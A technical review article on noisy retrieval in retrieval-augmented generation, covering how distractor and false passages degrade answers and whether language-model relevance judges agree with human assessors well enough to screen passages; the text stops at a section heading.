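# Noisy retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation, and whether language models can judge which passages are useful

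## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how retrieval goes wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents outside its training data. A search component looks up passages related to the question, software copies them into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the name in 2020. The method is useful for facts that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as a company's internal records or anything that changed after training.

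Some of the passages the search returns are irrelevant, misleading or wrong, and they go into the same prompt as the useful ones. One proposed remedy is to have a language model judge the passages first and discard the bad ones. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on how bad passages get into the prompt and how they affect the answer.

### From documents to an answer

A RAG system first splits its documents into passages, usually called chunks. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million non-overlapping passages, most of them 100 words long.

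Splitting documents into passages can cause errors before any search begins. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind companies use and catalogued its mistakes. The pipeline split one document just after a sentence reporting that a holiday company had launched an online booking platform in April 2019. The passage that reached the model mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the source did not specify which platform. Another passage explained why typhoons strike the Philippines but called it "the country", so the search scored the passage too low to return. Letting neighbouring passages overlap a little, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, prevents some of these errors.

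The system then indexes the passages. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector or embedding, computes a vector for every passage, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question *q* arrives, an encoder computes a vector for it too. The retriever scores each passage *d* by the dot product of the two vectors, s(q, d) = **q** · **d**, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. This method is called dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, an older method, scores passages by the words they share with the question, and BM25 is its standard formula. Many systems use both, because sparse retrieval is good at matching exact names and numbers and dense retrieval is good at matching paraphrases.

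Many pipelines then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and gives the passage a new score. It is too slow to run on the whole collection, so it scores only the retriever's top results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reranks the top 25. A reranker can reorder these passages but cannot add to them. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examined 50 failed searches for questions that need facts from several passages. In about 40% of them, at least one needed passage was outside the top 100, so reranking those 100 would not have recovered it.

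The software then builds the prompt from an instruction, the passages and the question. A typical recent set-up, from *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), gives GPT-5 five passages and an instruction to answer from them. The stricter prompt in *The Power of Noise* required the model to extract a short answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

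The generator, a language model, then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(yᵢ | q, D, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where q is the question, D is the set of passages, and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. Nothing in this expression marks a passage as good or bad, so every passage in D can shift the probabilities.

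### Why a similarity score finds the topic and may miss the answer

A dense retriever encodes each passage as a single list of numbers, called a vector, before it receives the question. The passage's subject, which runs through every sentence, will tend to affect this vector more than a fact that appears once. The question's vector also mostly reflects its subject. Two passages about Napoleon's horse can therefore both be close to a question about the horse's colour, even if only one gives the colour.

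Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, showed that retrieval models can score a passage without the answer above one that contains it. For each of 250 questions, they wrote two passages. One repeated the name of the question's subject and added a sentence about it that lacked the answer. The other stated the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one passage repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews, while the other named Ubisoft in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. Eight retrieval models scored the passage containing the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of the pairs, depending on the model.

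Those pairs are designed to make retrievers fail, and real documents seldom put a fact in text about something else. In a milder test, both passages opened with a sentence about the subject, but only one contained the answer. The better models favoured the passage with the answer, though often less strongly than they favoured short passages or exact matches of a name. Contriever, an older model trained without labelled examples, tended to favour the passage without the answer. It was also the default retriever in *The Power of Noise*, so this tendency may have affected that paper's results.

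Retrieval scores can also favour a particular answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared sentences that were identical except for the answer they named. Across eight retrievers, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding models, the more probability the underlying language model gave to one answer over another, the more the retriever favoured the sentence naming it (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence with the likely answer stated a different relation and so did not answer the question. The sentences were built from templates, so the size of the effect on real text is uncertain. But the finding suggests that when a fact has changed since training, a retriever may favour passages with the old answer.

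### Kinds of passage

*The Power of Noise* uses the question of what colour Napoleon's horse was to distinguish types of passage. An answer passage contains the correct colour; datasets usually mark one such passage as "gold". A distractor is close to the topic but lacks the answer, such as a passage on the colour of the horse of Joséphine, Napoleon's first wife. A passage can also give the wrong colour for Napoleon's own horse. A random passage, such as a list of Android versions, is unrelated to the question. Retrievers seldom return random passages, and researchers mostly add them on purpose, as a comparison.

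Distractors vary in how much trouble they cause. In their 2025 paper Cuconasu and colleagues put a number on this, using a measure that Amiraz and colleagues had proposed. They gave a model the question and one passage without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not help. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, d) = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | q, d)

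They called a passage a hard distractor if this score was above 0.8. The score depends on both the passage and the model (Qwen 2.5 7B in their measurements), so a hard distractor for one model may be harmless to another.

The distinction between a distractor and a false passage is unclear in practice. For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 16,331 Reddit documents about claims by American presidential candidates. They labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict on the claim from that document alone, and about 11% met this criterion. Most of these misled through framing or omission, and few stated an outright falsehood.

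A passage without the answer doesn't always do harm, either. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put different sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the model's raw score for "Berlin". A sentence naming Berlin as the capital raised the score by 4.8, one naming Munich lowered it by 2.6, and an unrelated sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, apparently because it demonstrated the task.

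### What a larger k brings in

Here is an invented search for the colour of Napoleon's horse. Suppose the reference answer is "grey" and the collection holds four answer passages.

| Rank | What the passage contains | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Napoleon's love of riding, and the names of his horses | distractor |
| 2 | A history of his grey Arabian | answer passage |
| 3 | A catalogue note on a painting of him on a grey horse | answer passage |
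| 4 | Joséphine's horse, a chestnut | distractor |
| 5 | A travel site that makes Napoleon's horse jet black | wrong answer |
| 6 | Horses lost on the march to Moscow | distractor |
| 7 | A horse skeleton in a museum | distractor |
| 8 | A servant's memoir that mentions "his little grey" | answer passage |
| 9 | Breeding at the imperial stud | distractor |
| 10 | A bay racehorse named Napoleon | distractor |

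Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* passages that are answer passages. Recall at *k* is the share of the collection's answer passages that appear in the top *k*. At k = 3, precision is 2/3 (67%) and recall is 2/4 (50%). At k = 10, precision falls to 3/10 (30%) and recall rises to 3/4 (75%). The longer list adds one answer passage and six noise passages, one of which is false. The fourth answer passage says that "the Emperor rode his usual grey", without using "Napoleon" or "horse", and ranks around 40th.

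Measurements on real questions show the same pattern. In *The Power of Noise*, BM25 retrieved at least one passage containing the answer for 30% of questions at k = 1, 52% at k = 4 and 67% at k = 10. The 2025 paper found that this share soon levels off as k grows, especially with a reranker, while precision keeps falling. In its pipeline with dense search and a reranker, the share of questions with at least one hard distractor rose from 53% at k = 5 to 66% at k = 10. With BM25 alone, it rose from 37% to 51%. Better search retrieved more answers and more hard distractors, presumably because both resemble the question.

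A larger *k* can still improve answers. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark built on the collected writings of single authors, raised *k* from 5 to 15, and the answers kept improving while precision fell. Leung and colleagues cut their pipeline's errors from 832 to 534 by changing how they split documents and passing more passages to the generator. They made both changes at once, so the share of the improvement due to the extra passages is unknown.

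### How an answer fails

Retrieval sometimes misses evidence needed to answer the question. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the question was about the financing of two companies, but the top-ranked passages were all about the same one. Searching again helps with some of these failures. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that a second search with reranking raised accuracy by 25.3% on questions where the needed passage had been missing. A second search made almost no difference when the annotated passage had already been retrieved but did not state the needed fact. In those cases, the answer's words often appeared elsewhere in the collection, but no passage stated the fact.

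In other cases, a distractor takes the place of the evidence. One question in the same error catalogue was which of two defendants got the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage with one defendant's eight-year term, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the generator named the wrong person. A distractor can also lead the generator to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. In one example, the documents didn't state where a retailer's shares trade, but the generator answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

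A false passage can do even more harm. Fayyaz and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences containing a plausible wrong answer, then put them in passages designed to score well with retrievers. The retrievers always ranked these passages above the true one. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the true passage, but did worse with the false passage than with no passage.

In the opposite failure, a model declines to answer a question even though it knows the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first sorted questions by whether a model could answer them unaided. Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, declined none of the questions it knew. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5% of those questions. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it again declined none.

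The most common failure varies by system. Leung and colleagues traced 377 errors by hand to the earliest stage that went wrong and attributed 161 to retrieval, 93 to generation, 77 to splitting and 46 to reranking. Their automatic classifier, which relied partly on a language model, matched their choice of stage only 57.8% of the time and assigned errors to the generator more often than they did.

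### How researchers score answers

Most of these experiments use short factual questions because a program can mark the answers. The program usually checks whether the response contains the text of a reference answer. This check is easy to run and gives consistent results, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

Checking whether a response contains the reference answer rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *The Power of Noise* acknowledges that if the reference is "President Roosevelt", the response "Roosevelt" fails. Exact match is stricter, because the whole response must equal the reference. On the riddles in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), it rejected about 47% of the responses that reviewers ultimately accepted, and correcting for this moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third. Riddle answers can be reworded more than dates and names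 can, so exact match probably rejects a smaller share of correct answers on typical questions.

String matching also accepts wrong answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, notes that if the reference is "Edward Hopper", the response "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" passes. Long responses have more chances to pass this way, and *MemLens* (2026) warns of inflated scores when a model's written reasoning happens to mention the reference. A RAG generator can therefore score a point by listing the answer from each passage without choosing one.

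Some researchers therefore use a language model to grade the answers, though it also makes errors. Tran tested this approach, found that the grader did not meet a standard set in advance, and kept string matching as the main score.

A plain accuracy score has two other limitations. It treats an abstention the same as a confident error, although the user would much rather have the abstention. It also doesn't show whether the passages contributed to a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B has a closed-book accuracy (its accuracy with no passages) of 92% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, compared with 50% on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, so a correct answer on TriviaQA is weak evidence that retrieval helped.

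Researchers who agree that retrieval brings in noise still disagree about the remedy. Some think a language model can judge passages well enough to remove the bad ones before the generator answers. Others think these judgements are too unreliable to determine which passages the generator uses. A third group thinks a sufficiently robust generator can answer well despite the noise, which would make screening unnecessary.

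## The case for letting a model screen passages before it answers

Similarity scores can rank a passage highly because it matches the question's topic, even if it doesn't contain the answer. A language model can read the question and the passage together and check whether the passage states the answer. A model that does this well can remove a distractor before it reaches the generator, even one that the retriever ranked first.

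There is decent evidence that language models rank passages better than similarity scores do. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a RAG track in 2025. The organisers combined a sparse and a dense retriever, then had a language model with 32 billion parameters rerank the results. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores on nDCG@30, which is higher when highly graded passages appear near the top of the first 30 results (1 is a perfect order). NIST's assessors graded the passages by hand. On their grades, the two retrievers together scored 0.601, the reranked list 0.646 and BM25 alone 0.347. The gain from the language model is modest, but it came on top of retrievers that were already good.

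Judging one passage also looks easier than answering from twenty. A judge only has to decide whether the passage contains the answer, while a generator has to find the answer among all twenty, ignore whatever contradicts it, and write a response. The generator can also be affected by the order of the passages and by distractors among them, neither of which can affect a judge that reads one passage at a time. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, shuffled the same retrieved documents ten times and found that the order alone changed how well a model answered. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a generator all the evidence for questions that need two facts. When they added a single distractor, performance fell by more than 26%.

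This part of the argument works best for questions that a single passage can answer. If the question is where the painter of a certain portrait was born, a passage about the painter's childhood looks irrelevant until the model has identified the painter.

The best-tested argument for screening is that search systems rank in nearly the same order whether models or people do the grading. Most of the studies behind this claim use the same grading prompt, and several screening systems now use that prompt or a close variant.

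### How a model judges a passage

There are four common procedures. The number of calls to the judge matters because a screening system must make them for every question while the user waits.

| Procedure | What the judge receives | What it returns | Calls for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes or no | the question and one passage | "Yes" or "No", with probabilities | 20 |
| Pointwise, graded | the question and one passage | a grade, usually 0 to 3 | 20 |
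| Pairwise | the question and two passages | the better of the two | 190, or 380 with both orders |
| Listwise | the question and all the passages | a reordered or shortened list | 1 long call |

**Yes or no.** The prompt asks whether the passage helps to answer the question. A bare "Yes" or "No" only sorts passages into two piles, so the software usually looks at the probabilities the model gives to the two words:

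score(q, d) = log p(Yes | q, d) − log p(No | q, d)

The score is zero when both words are equally likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A system can sort passages by score and choose a cutoff.

Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, did something similar with Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities rather than text. For each question, they took BM25's top 1,000 web passages, asked Jev whether each one directly answered the question, and sorted them by the probability of yes. nDCG@10 rose from 0.333 to 0.633. Language models had also produced the reference grades for that collection, so the true gain may be smaller. On legal documents that human experts had graded, where Jev used a graded scale, the score rose only from 0.356 to 0.403. The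 company behind Jev says it costs up to a hundred times less to run than the largest language models. If that is accurate, the expense of twenty extra calls per question is a much weaker objection.

**Graded.** The best-known grading prompt belongs to UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built to reproduce a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The prompt defines four grades:

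- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the question.
- 1: the passage seems related but does not answer the question.
- 2: the passage has some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: the passage is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer.

A random passage should score 0, a distractor 1, and an answer passage 2 or 3, so a natural screening rule is to keep passages that score 2 or higher.

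The prompt then breaks the task into steps. The model should consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to decide on a final grade.

For example, in the invented search for the colour of Napoleon's horse, suppose the passage from the servant's memoir reads: "We broke camp before dawn. The coffee was bad and the Emperor said so. Towards noon Napoleon called for his little grey and rode ahead to see the bridge." The intent is to learn the colour of a horse that Napoleon rode. The match is partial, since the last sentence gives the colour but most of the passage is about something else. The source is a first-hand account, so there is no obvious reason to distrust it. The grade should be 2.

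Small changes to the passage can change its grade. If the servant had written a paragraph only about the grey horse, it would get a 3. Without the word "grey", the passage would get a 1, because it would still put Napoleon on a horse but give no colour. The travel site passage that describes the horse as jet black is harder to grade. It directly addresses the question and gives an exact answer, so it should get a 3 on the scale. Only the trustworthiness step could lower the grade, and a judge that doesn't already know the colour has little basis for doubting the answer.

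UMBRELA's prompt tells the model to output only the final grade, whereas the Bing prompt it is based on had the model first write scores for match and trustworthiness. With UMBRELA's prompt, a model that doesn't reason before it replies never writes down those two judgments and may not work through them.

The wording of the scale has also changed. For TREC 2024, a passage could score 3 with a partial answer as long as it was dedicated to the question. In 2025 the questions became long requests with several parts, and the organisers moved to a scale from 0 to 4 based on how many parts a passage covers in detail. A passage scored 2 for covering one part, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. A cut-off at 2 is therefore not quite the same rule from one version to another.

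In **pairwise** judging, the model sees two passages and picks the one that answers the question better. The software repeats this for other pairs and ranks passages by how many comparisons they win. Running each pair in both orders guards against bias towards whichever passage comes first. Comparing two texts is often easier than grading one on an absolute scale, but it only produces a ranking. If all twenty passages are distractors, one of them still ranks first, so the system needs another rule to decide what to discard.

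A **listwise** judge reads all the passages at once and returns either the ones to keep or a new order. This lets it choose passages that complement each other, which should help with the portrait question. But a judge reading twenty passages in one prompt has to deal with much the same irrelevant text as the generator, so the argument that judging is the easier task is weaker here.

### From verdicts to answers

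A few systems from 2023 and early 2024 first built these judgements into RAG, and they used the judgements in quite different ways.

Self-RAG, from Akari Asai and colleagues in 2023, trains one model both to judge passages and to write the answer. The model is a version of Llama 2 with extra tokens, called reflection tokens, which it writes within its text. It first writes a token that marks whether it needs to retrieve anything. If it does, it handles each retrieved passage separately. It writes a token for whether the passage is relevant, then a sentence or so of the answer, then a token for whether the passage fully, partly or not at all supports that sentence, and a token that rates the sentence's usefulness from 1 to 5. The software adds up the probabilities of the favourable tokens, combines them with the probability of the text itself, and keeps the best candidate. A bad passage can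 still produce a bad candidate, but that candidate should score too low to be kept. The process then repeats for the next part of the answer.

The model has to learn these tokens. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label examples, trained a smaller critic model on them, and used the critic to insert reflection tokens into the generator's training text. This takes more work than writing a prompt, and the method works only with the model that was trained for it.

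Corrective RAG, which Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the generator unchanged and adds a small separate evaluator that scores every passage. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system relies on the retrieved passages. It splits them into short strips, scores the strips, drops the low-scoring ones and joins the rest. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web. In all other cases, it uses both the cleaned passages and the web results.

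Removing bad passages can't help when the retriever never found the answer, because the generator is left with only what it learned in training. The fallback search addresses this weakness, so a judge that can trigger another search is more useful than one that can only reject passages.

In Chain-of-Note, from Wenhao Yu and colleagues in 2023, the model writes a short note on each passage before it answers. It notes whether the passage contains the answer, only gives context from which the answer might be inferred, or is irrelevant. If the model judges every passage irrelevant and doesn't know the answer itself, it should reply that it doesn't know. The distractors stay in the prompt, so this is a mild form of screening at most. Its advantage is that a wrong note does less damage than a wrong deletion, because the model can still read the passage when it writes the answer.

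MAIN-RAG, by Chang and colleagues, is slightly later and needs no training. Its three "agents" are, by default, the same model with three different prompts. The retriever returns up to twenty documents, and the first agent drafts an answer from each document alone. The second agent receives the document, the question and the draft, and answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the document supports answering the question. The software turns this into a score with the formula above. The third agent writes the final answer from the documents left after filtering, with the highest-scoring one first.

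The unusual part is the threshold. Chang and colleagues noticed that the best cut-off varied a lot between questions, so a fixed number would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. They also noticed that Mistral 7B gave relevant documents high scores in a narrow band, while the scores of noisy documents were spread widely. So they set the threshold for each question at the mean of its scores:

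τ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

If three documents score 3.8, 2.5 and 4.2, the threshold is their mean, 3.5, and the system drops the second document. To filter less strictly, the system can lower the threshold by some multiple of the scores' standard deviation.

This rule adapts to the question, but it always keeps at least one document, even if all twenty are useless, because some score is always at or above the mean. It also drops at least one unless all the scores are equal, even if all twenty contain the answer. The lenient version fixes the second problem but not the first, and MAIN-RAG has no fallback search.

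Chang and colleagues report that answer accuracy was 2% to 11% higher with screening than with ordinary RAG on four question-answering benchmarks. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are small and now old, so the gain may not carry over to a stronger generator.

A system from December 2025 gives a better idea of what exactly the judge contributes. Iratni and colleagues worked on questions that need two to four facts. A small classifier first predicts how many passages the question needs. Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, then receives the retrieved candidates and returns a list of that many passages, and the generator answers from those. On the benchmark MuSiQue, with their best retrieval set-up, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference changed as follows:

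| What the generator received | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The top five passages | 0.177 |
| The predicted number of passages, in the retriever's order | 0.162 |
| The predicted number of passages, chosen by Mistral Nemo | 0.199 |
| As many passages as Mistral Nemo chose to keep | 0.171 |

Keeping only the top-ranked passages made the answers worse because it removed evidence along with the noise. Having a model choose the passages improved the answers, including on two other benchmarks. But the benefit disappeared when the model also had to decide how many passages to keep, so it seems to have ordered them well but chosen the cutoff poorly. The generator was Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model much weaker than the one choosing the passages, so some of the improvement may simply come from having the stronger model do more of the reading.

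For current practice, a good example is the system that Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, entered in this year's track. It searches 553 million web documents for material to answer long requests, and it combines several of the procedures above:

1. GPT-4.1 mini turns the request into as many as seven BM25 queries. Each retrieves 200 documents, and the software removes near-duplicates and merges the results into a pool of 100.
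2. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B, grade each document with an UMBRELA prompt. GPT-4.1 mini gives it another grade from 0 to 100.
3. The software orders the pool by a weighted sum of these grades and the original search rank. Qwen's grade has the largest weight.
4. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the top 30 and reorders them listwise. The final order gives this step slightly more weight than the previous one.
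5. The system drops every document that neither small model graded 2 or higher, though it always keeps at least one.

On average, 56 documents survived, and 45.5% of them were relevant by the track's official grades. That is fairly low for a list that two judges had already screened, but a document needed only one favourable grade to survive.

The number of documents a rule like this keeps depends heavily on the judge. On the team's development questions, Ministral graded 75.9% of the documents 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 graded 49.4% that high. The same cut-off would keep about 50% more documents with Ministral than with GPT-5.5.

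The team's answer generator used the top 40 documents from before the last step, not the shortened list. It extracted short claims from those documents and assembled its answer from the claims. The judges' grades still mattered a great deal, since they influenced the ranking and so helped determine which 40 of the 100 documents the generator received. But the yes-or-no cut had no effect on the answer. Together with the result from Iratni and colleagues, this suggests that the safest way to use a judge is to let it order the passages and to set the length of the list by some other means.

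### How well models' grades match people's

Automatic judges were useful for evaluating search engines before they were useful for RAG. To find out whether a change improves its results, a search company needs people to grade thousands of documents, which is slow and expensive. The company can use a model's grades instead if they lead to the same conclusions.

Studies of this question rely on two statistics. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single grades and corrects for luck:

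κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same search systems. It is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means that about one pair in twenty appears in opposite orders.

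To rank the systems, researchers first give each one a score, usually nDCG. Each passage contributes its grade *g*, discounted by its rank *i*, and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order:

DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), nDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k

Suppose a search returns three passages with grades 1, 3 and 0, in that order. The first contributes 1 and the second 3/1.58, for a total of 2.89. The best order would have given 3.63, so nDCG is 0.80, a fifth below the perfect score of 1, because the distractor is ranked first.

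Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe the method used at Bing. Their public test used 3,000 question-document pairs from an old TREC collection, in which the people who graded the documents had also written the questions. The model was an in-house version of GPT-4. They tried 32 prompts, made by switching five features on or off, and measured each one's agreement with the original assessors using kappa, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. When a second group of trained people regraded documents from another TREC collection, their kappa with the first group was 0.52. The best prompts therefore agreed with the original assessors about as well as other people might have, though the worst did only slightly better than chance.

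Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before the overall grade helped most, raising kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater made agreement slightly worse. When the team paraphrased the best prompt 42 times, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why one wording beat another. Anyone who builds a judge should probably test several phrasings against human grades before trusting it.

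Thomas and colleagues then ranked 110 entries to the TREC evaluation, once with each set of grades. Tau between the two rankings was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure of search quality, and the top three entries were the same every time. When questions were ranked by how hard they were for a search system, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44.

Bing's internal results are stronger. Their reference grades came from the people who had made the searches, who presumably know best what they were looking for. Measured against these grades, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers and cost a twentieth as much. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate. Bing has used language models alongside expert graders for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Outsiders can't check these figures because the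 data, the prompt and the model are private.

UMBRELA is a version of the method that others could check, and it used the publicly available GPT-4o to regrade passages from TREC's Deep Learning track for 2019 to 2023. Agreement with the original grades was only fair on the four-point scale, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37. It rose to between 0.42 and 0.50 when the grades were merged into relevant (2 and 3) and not relevant (0 and 1). Search systems still ranked in nearly the same order under both sets of grades, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

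Some of the disagreements were arguably the assessors' mistakes. For a question about the daily life of Thai people, a human assessor gave the top grade to a passage on the meaning of the stripes in the Thai flag, while GPT-4o gave it 0. Cases like this mean that a low kappa understates how good the model is. How often they occur is unclear, since the examples come from spot checks.

These questions and their human grades had been public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them. The TREC 2024 study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), was designed to avoid this by using fresh questions from Bing's logs, collected shortly before the deadline. It covered 77 entries from 19 teams. NIST's assessors graded an average of 332 passages for each of 27 questions without help from a model, and UMBRELA, again using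 GPT-4o, graded the same passages.

| Measure of search quality | Tau, averaged over all 27 questions first | Tau on single questions, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

The first column shows the main result. On nDCG@20, about 5 or 6 of every 100 pairs of systems swapped places when the model's grades replaced the people's. On a single question, about 22 of every 100 pairs did. Errors on individual passages partly cancel out when a system's score is averaged over many questions, which can't happen with only one. With nine questions, tau on nDCG@20 had already dropped to 0.77.

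A screening judge works on one question at a time, and its errors on that question directly affect the prompt. The lower column therefore better indicates how it would perform, though even that averages over many passages. However, no second person graded the same 27 questions, so it isn't known how much two people would have differed. The study also compared assessors who could see the model's grades with the fully automatic method, and found no clear sign that human help made the rankings more accurate.

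Again, the model sometimes read a document better than the assessor did. One question asked what change Marius made in the Roman empire, and one document described him in a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the document a 3, while the assessor marked it as not relevant. Overall, though, UMBRELA gave higher relevance ratings than the assessors, a point that critics of screening stress.

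The result also depends on having a capable model. Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, ran the UMBRELA prompt with two models on three TREC collections, including the one from 2024. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. GPT-4o reached 0.49 to 0.58 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.20 to 0.34. GPT-4o did as well with summaries of about 80 tokens as with the full documents, so a judge may not need the full text.

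Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. At TREC 2025, a group of models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded passages for 46 entries on 22 long requests. The same two entries came first and second, and the same four came last, whether ranked by the models' grades or the human assessors' grades. In a separate task, teams submitted automatic grades on a five-point scale, and even the best matched the human grades only 30% to 34% of the time.

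The most informative replication is *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, August 2026), because several people graded the same documents. Four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court graded 812 pairs, each a query and a legal document, from 0 to 2. Three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4, graded the same pairs with two prompts each. Weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors and 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and an auditor. So on single documents, these models agreed with the auditors less than the auditors agreed with each other.

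The results were different for ranking 15 search systems by nDCG@10. The models' rankings matched the ranking from the auditors' combined grades with a tau of 0.81 to 0.92. Two of the individual auditors reached 0.92 and 0.94, and the other two only 0.54. Those two had left more than a tenth of the pairs ungraded, which may explain part of the gap. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, which limited the variety of the test.

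Fernandes and colleagues also checked measures that treat each document as either relevant or not. The models did less well on these, with a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 for precision at 10 and 0.77 to 0.85 for recall at 10. They recommend against using models' grades to compare systems on either measure. Screening also reduces each grade to a decision to keep or discard a passage, so these figures are more relevant to it than the nDCG figures.

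## The case against trusting a model's relevance judgements

A model can rank search systems almost exactly as people do and still make too many mistakes on single passages to be a good screen. Comparing search systems involves averaging thousands of grades, so errors can cancel out, but screening acts on each grade separately. A single mistake can add a distractor to the generator's input or remove the only passage that contains the answer.

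### How a poor judge can rank search systems correctly

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of answer passages but also 20% of noise passages. It grades 1,000 passages from each of two search systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passages among the 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Answer passages the judge accepts | 450 | 360 |
| Noise passages the judge accepts | 100 | 120 |
| Share the judge accepts | 55% | 48% |

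Both shares are too high, but system A still comes out ahead, as it should. If *p* is the true share of answer passages, *a* the rate at which the judge accepts them and *b* the rate at which it accepts noise, the measured share is

m = a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p

The better system gets the higher score as long as *a* is greater than *b* and both rates are the same for every system. Chance has little effect on the scores when the sample is large. If the errors are independent, they typically move system A's score by about 1 percentage point over 1,000 passages and about 11 points over ten.

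If the same judge screens 20 passages for one question, 5 of them answer passages and 15 noise, it keeps on average 4.5 answer passages and 3 noise passages. This reduces the share of noise in what the generator reads from 75% to 40%. But the judge removes all 15 noise passages for only about 4% of such questions (0.8¹⁵), and when the search has found just one answer passage, the judge deletes it one time in ten.

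Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern with Brazilian legal documents. On their scale from 0 to 2, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded only 0.08 higher than the auditors on average, because its overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out. A typical individual grade was off by 0.46. GPT-5 mini did worse on both measures, grading 0.47 too high on average, with a typical grade off by 0.60. Yet with the same simple prompt, GPT-5 mini ranked the 15 search systems more like the auditors did (a Kendall's tau of 0.92, against 0.81 for DeepSeek). DeepSeek also reached 0.92 when the prompt asked for a short justification first, although its individual grades became slightly less accurate. A model's record at ranking systems is therefore a poor basis for choosing it to screen passages.

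### How four small models graded single passages

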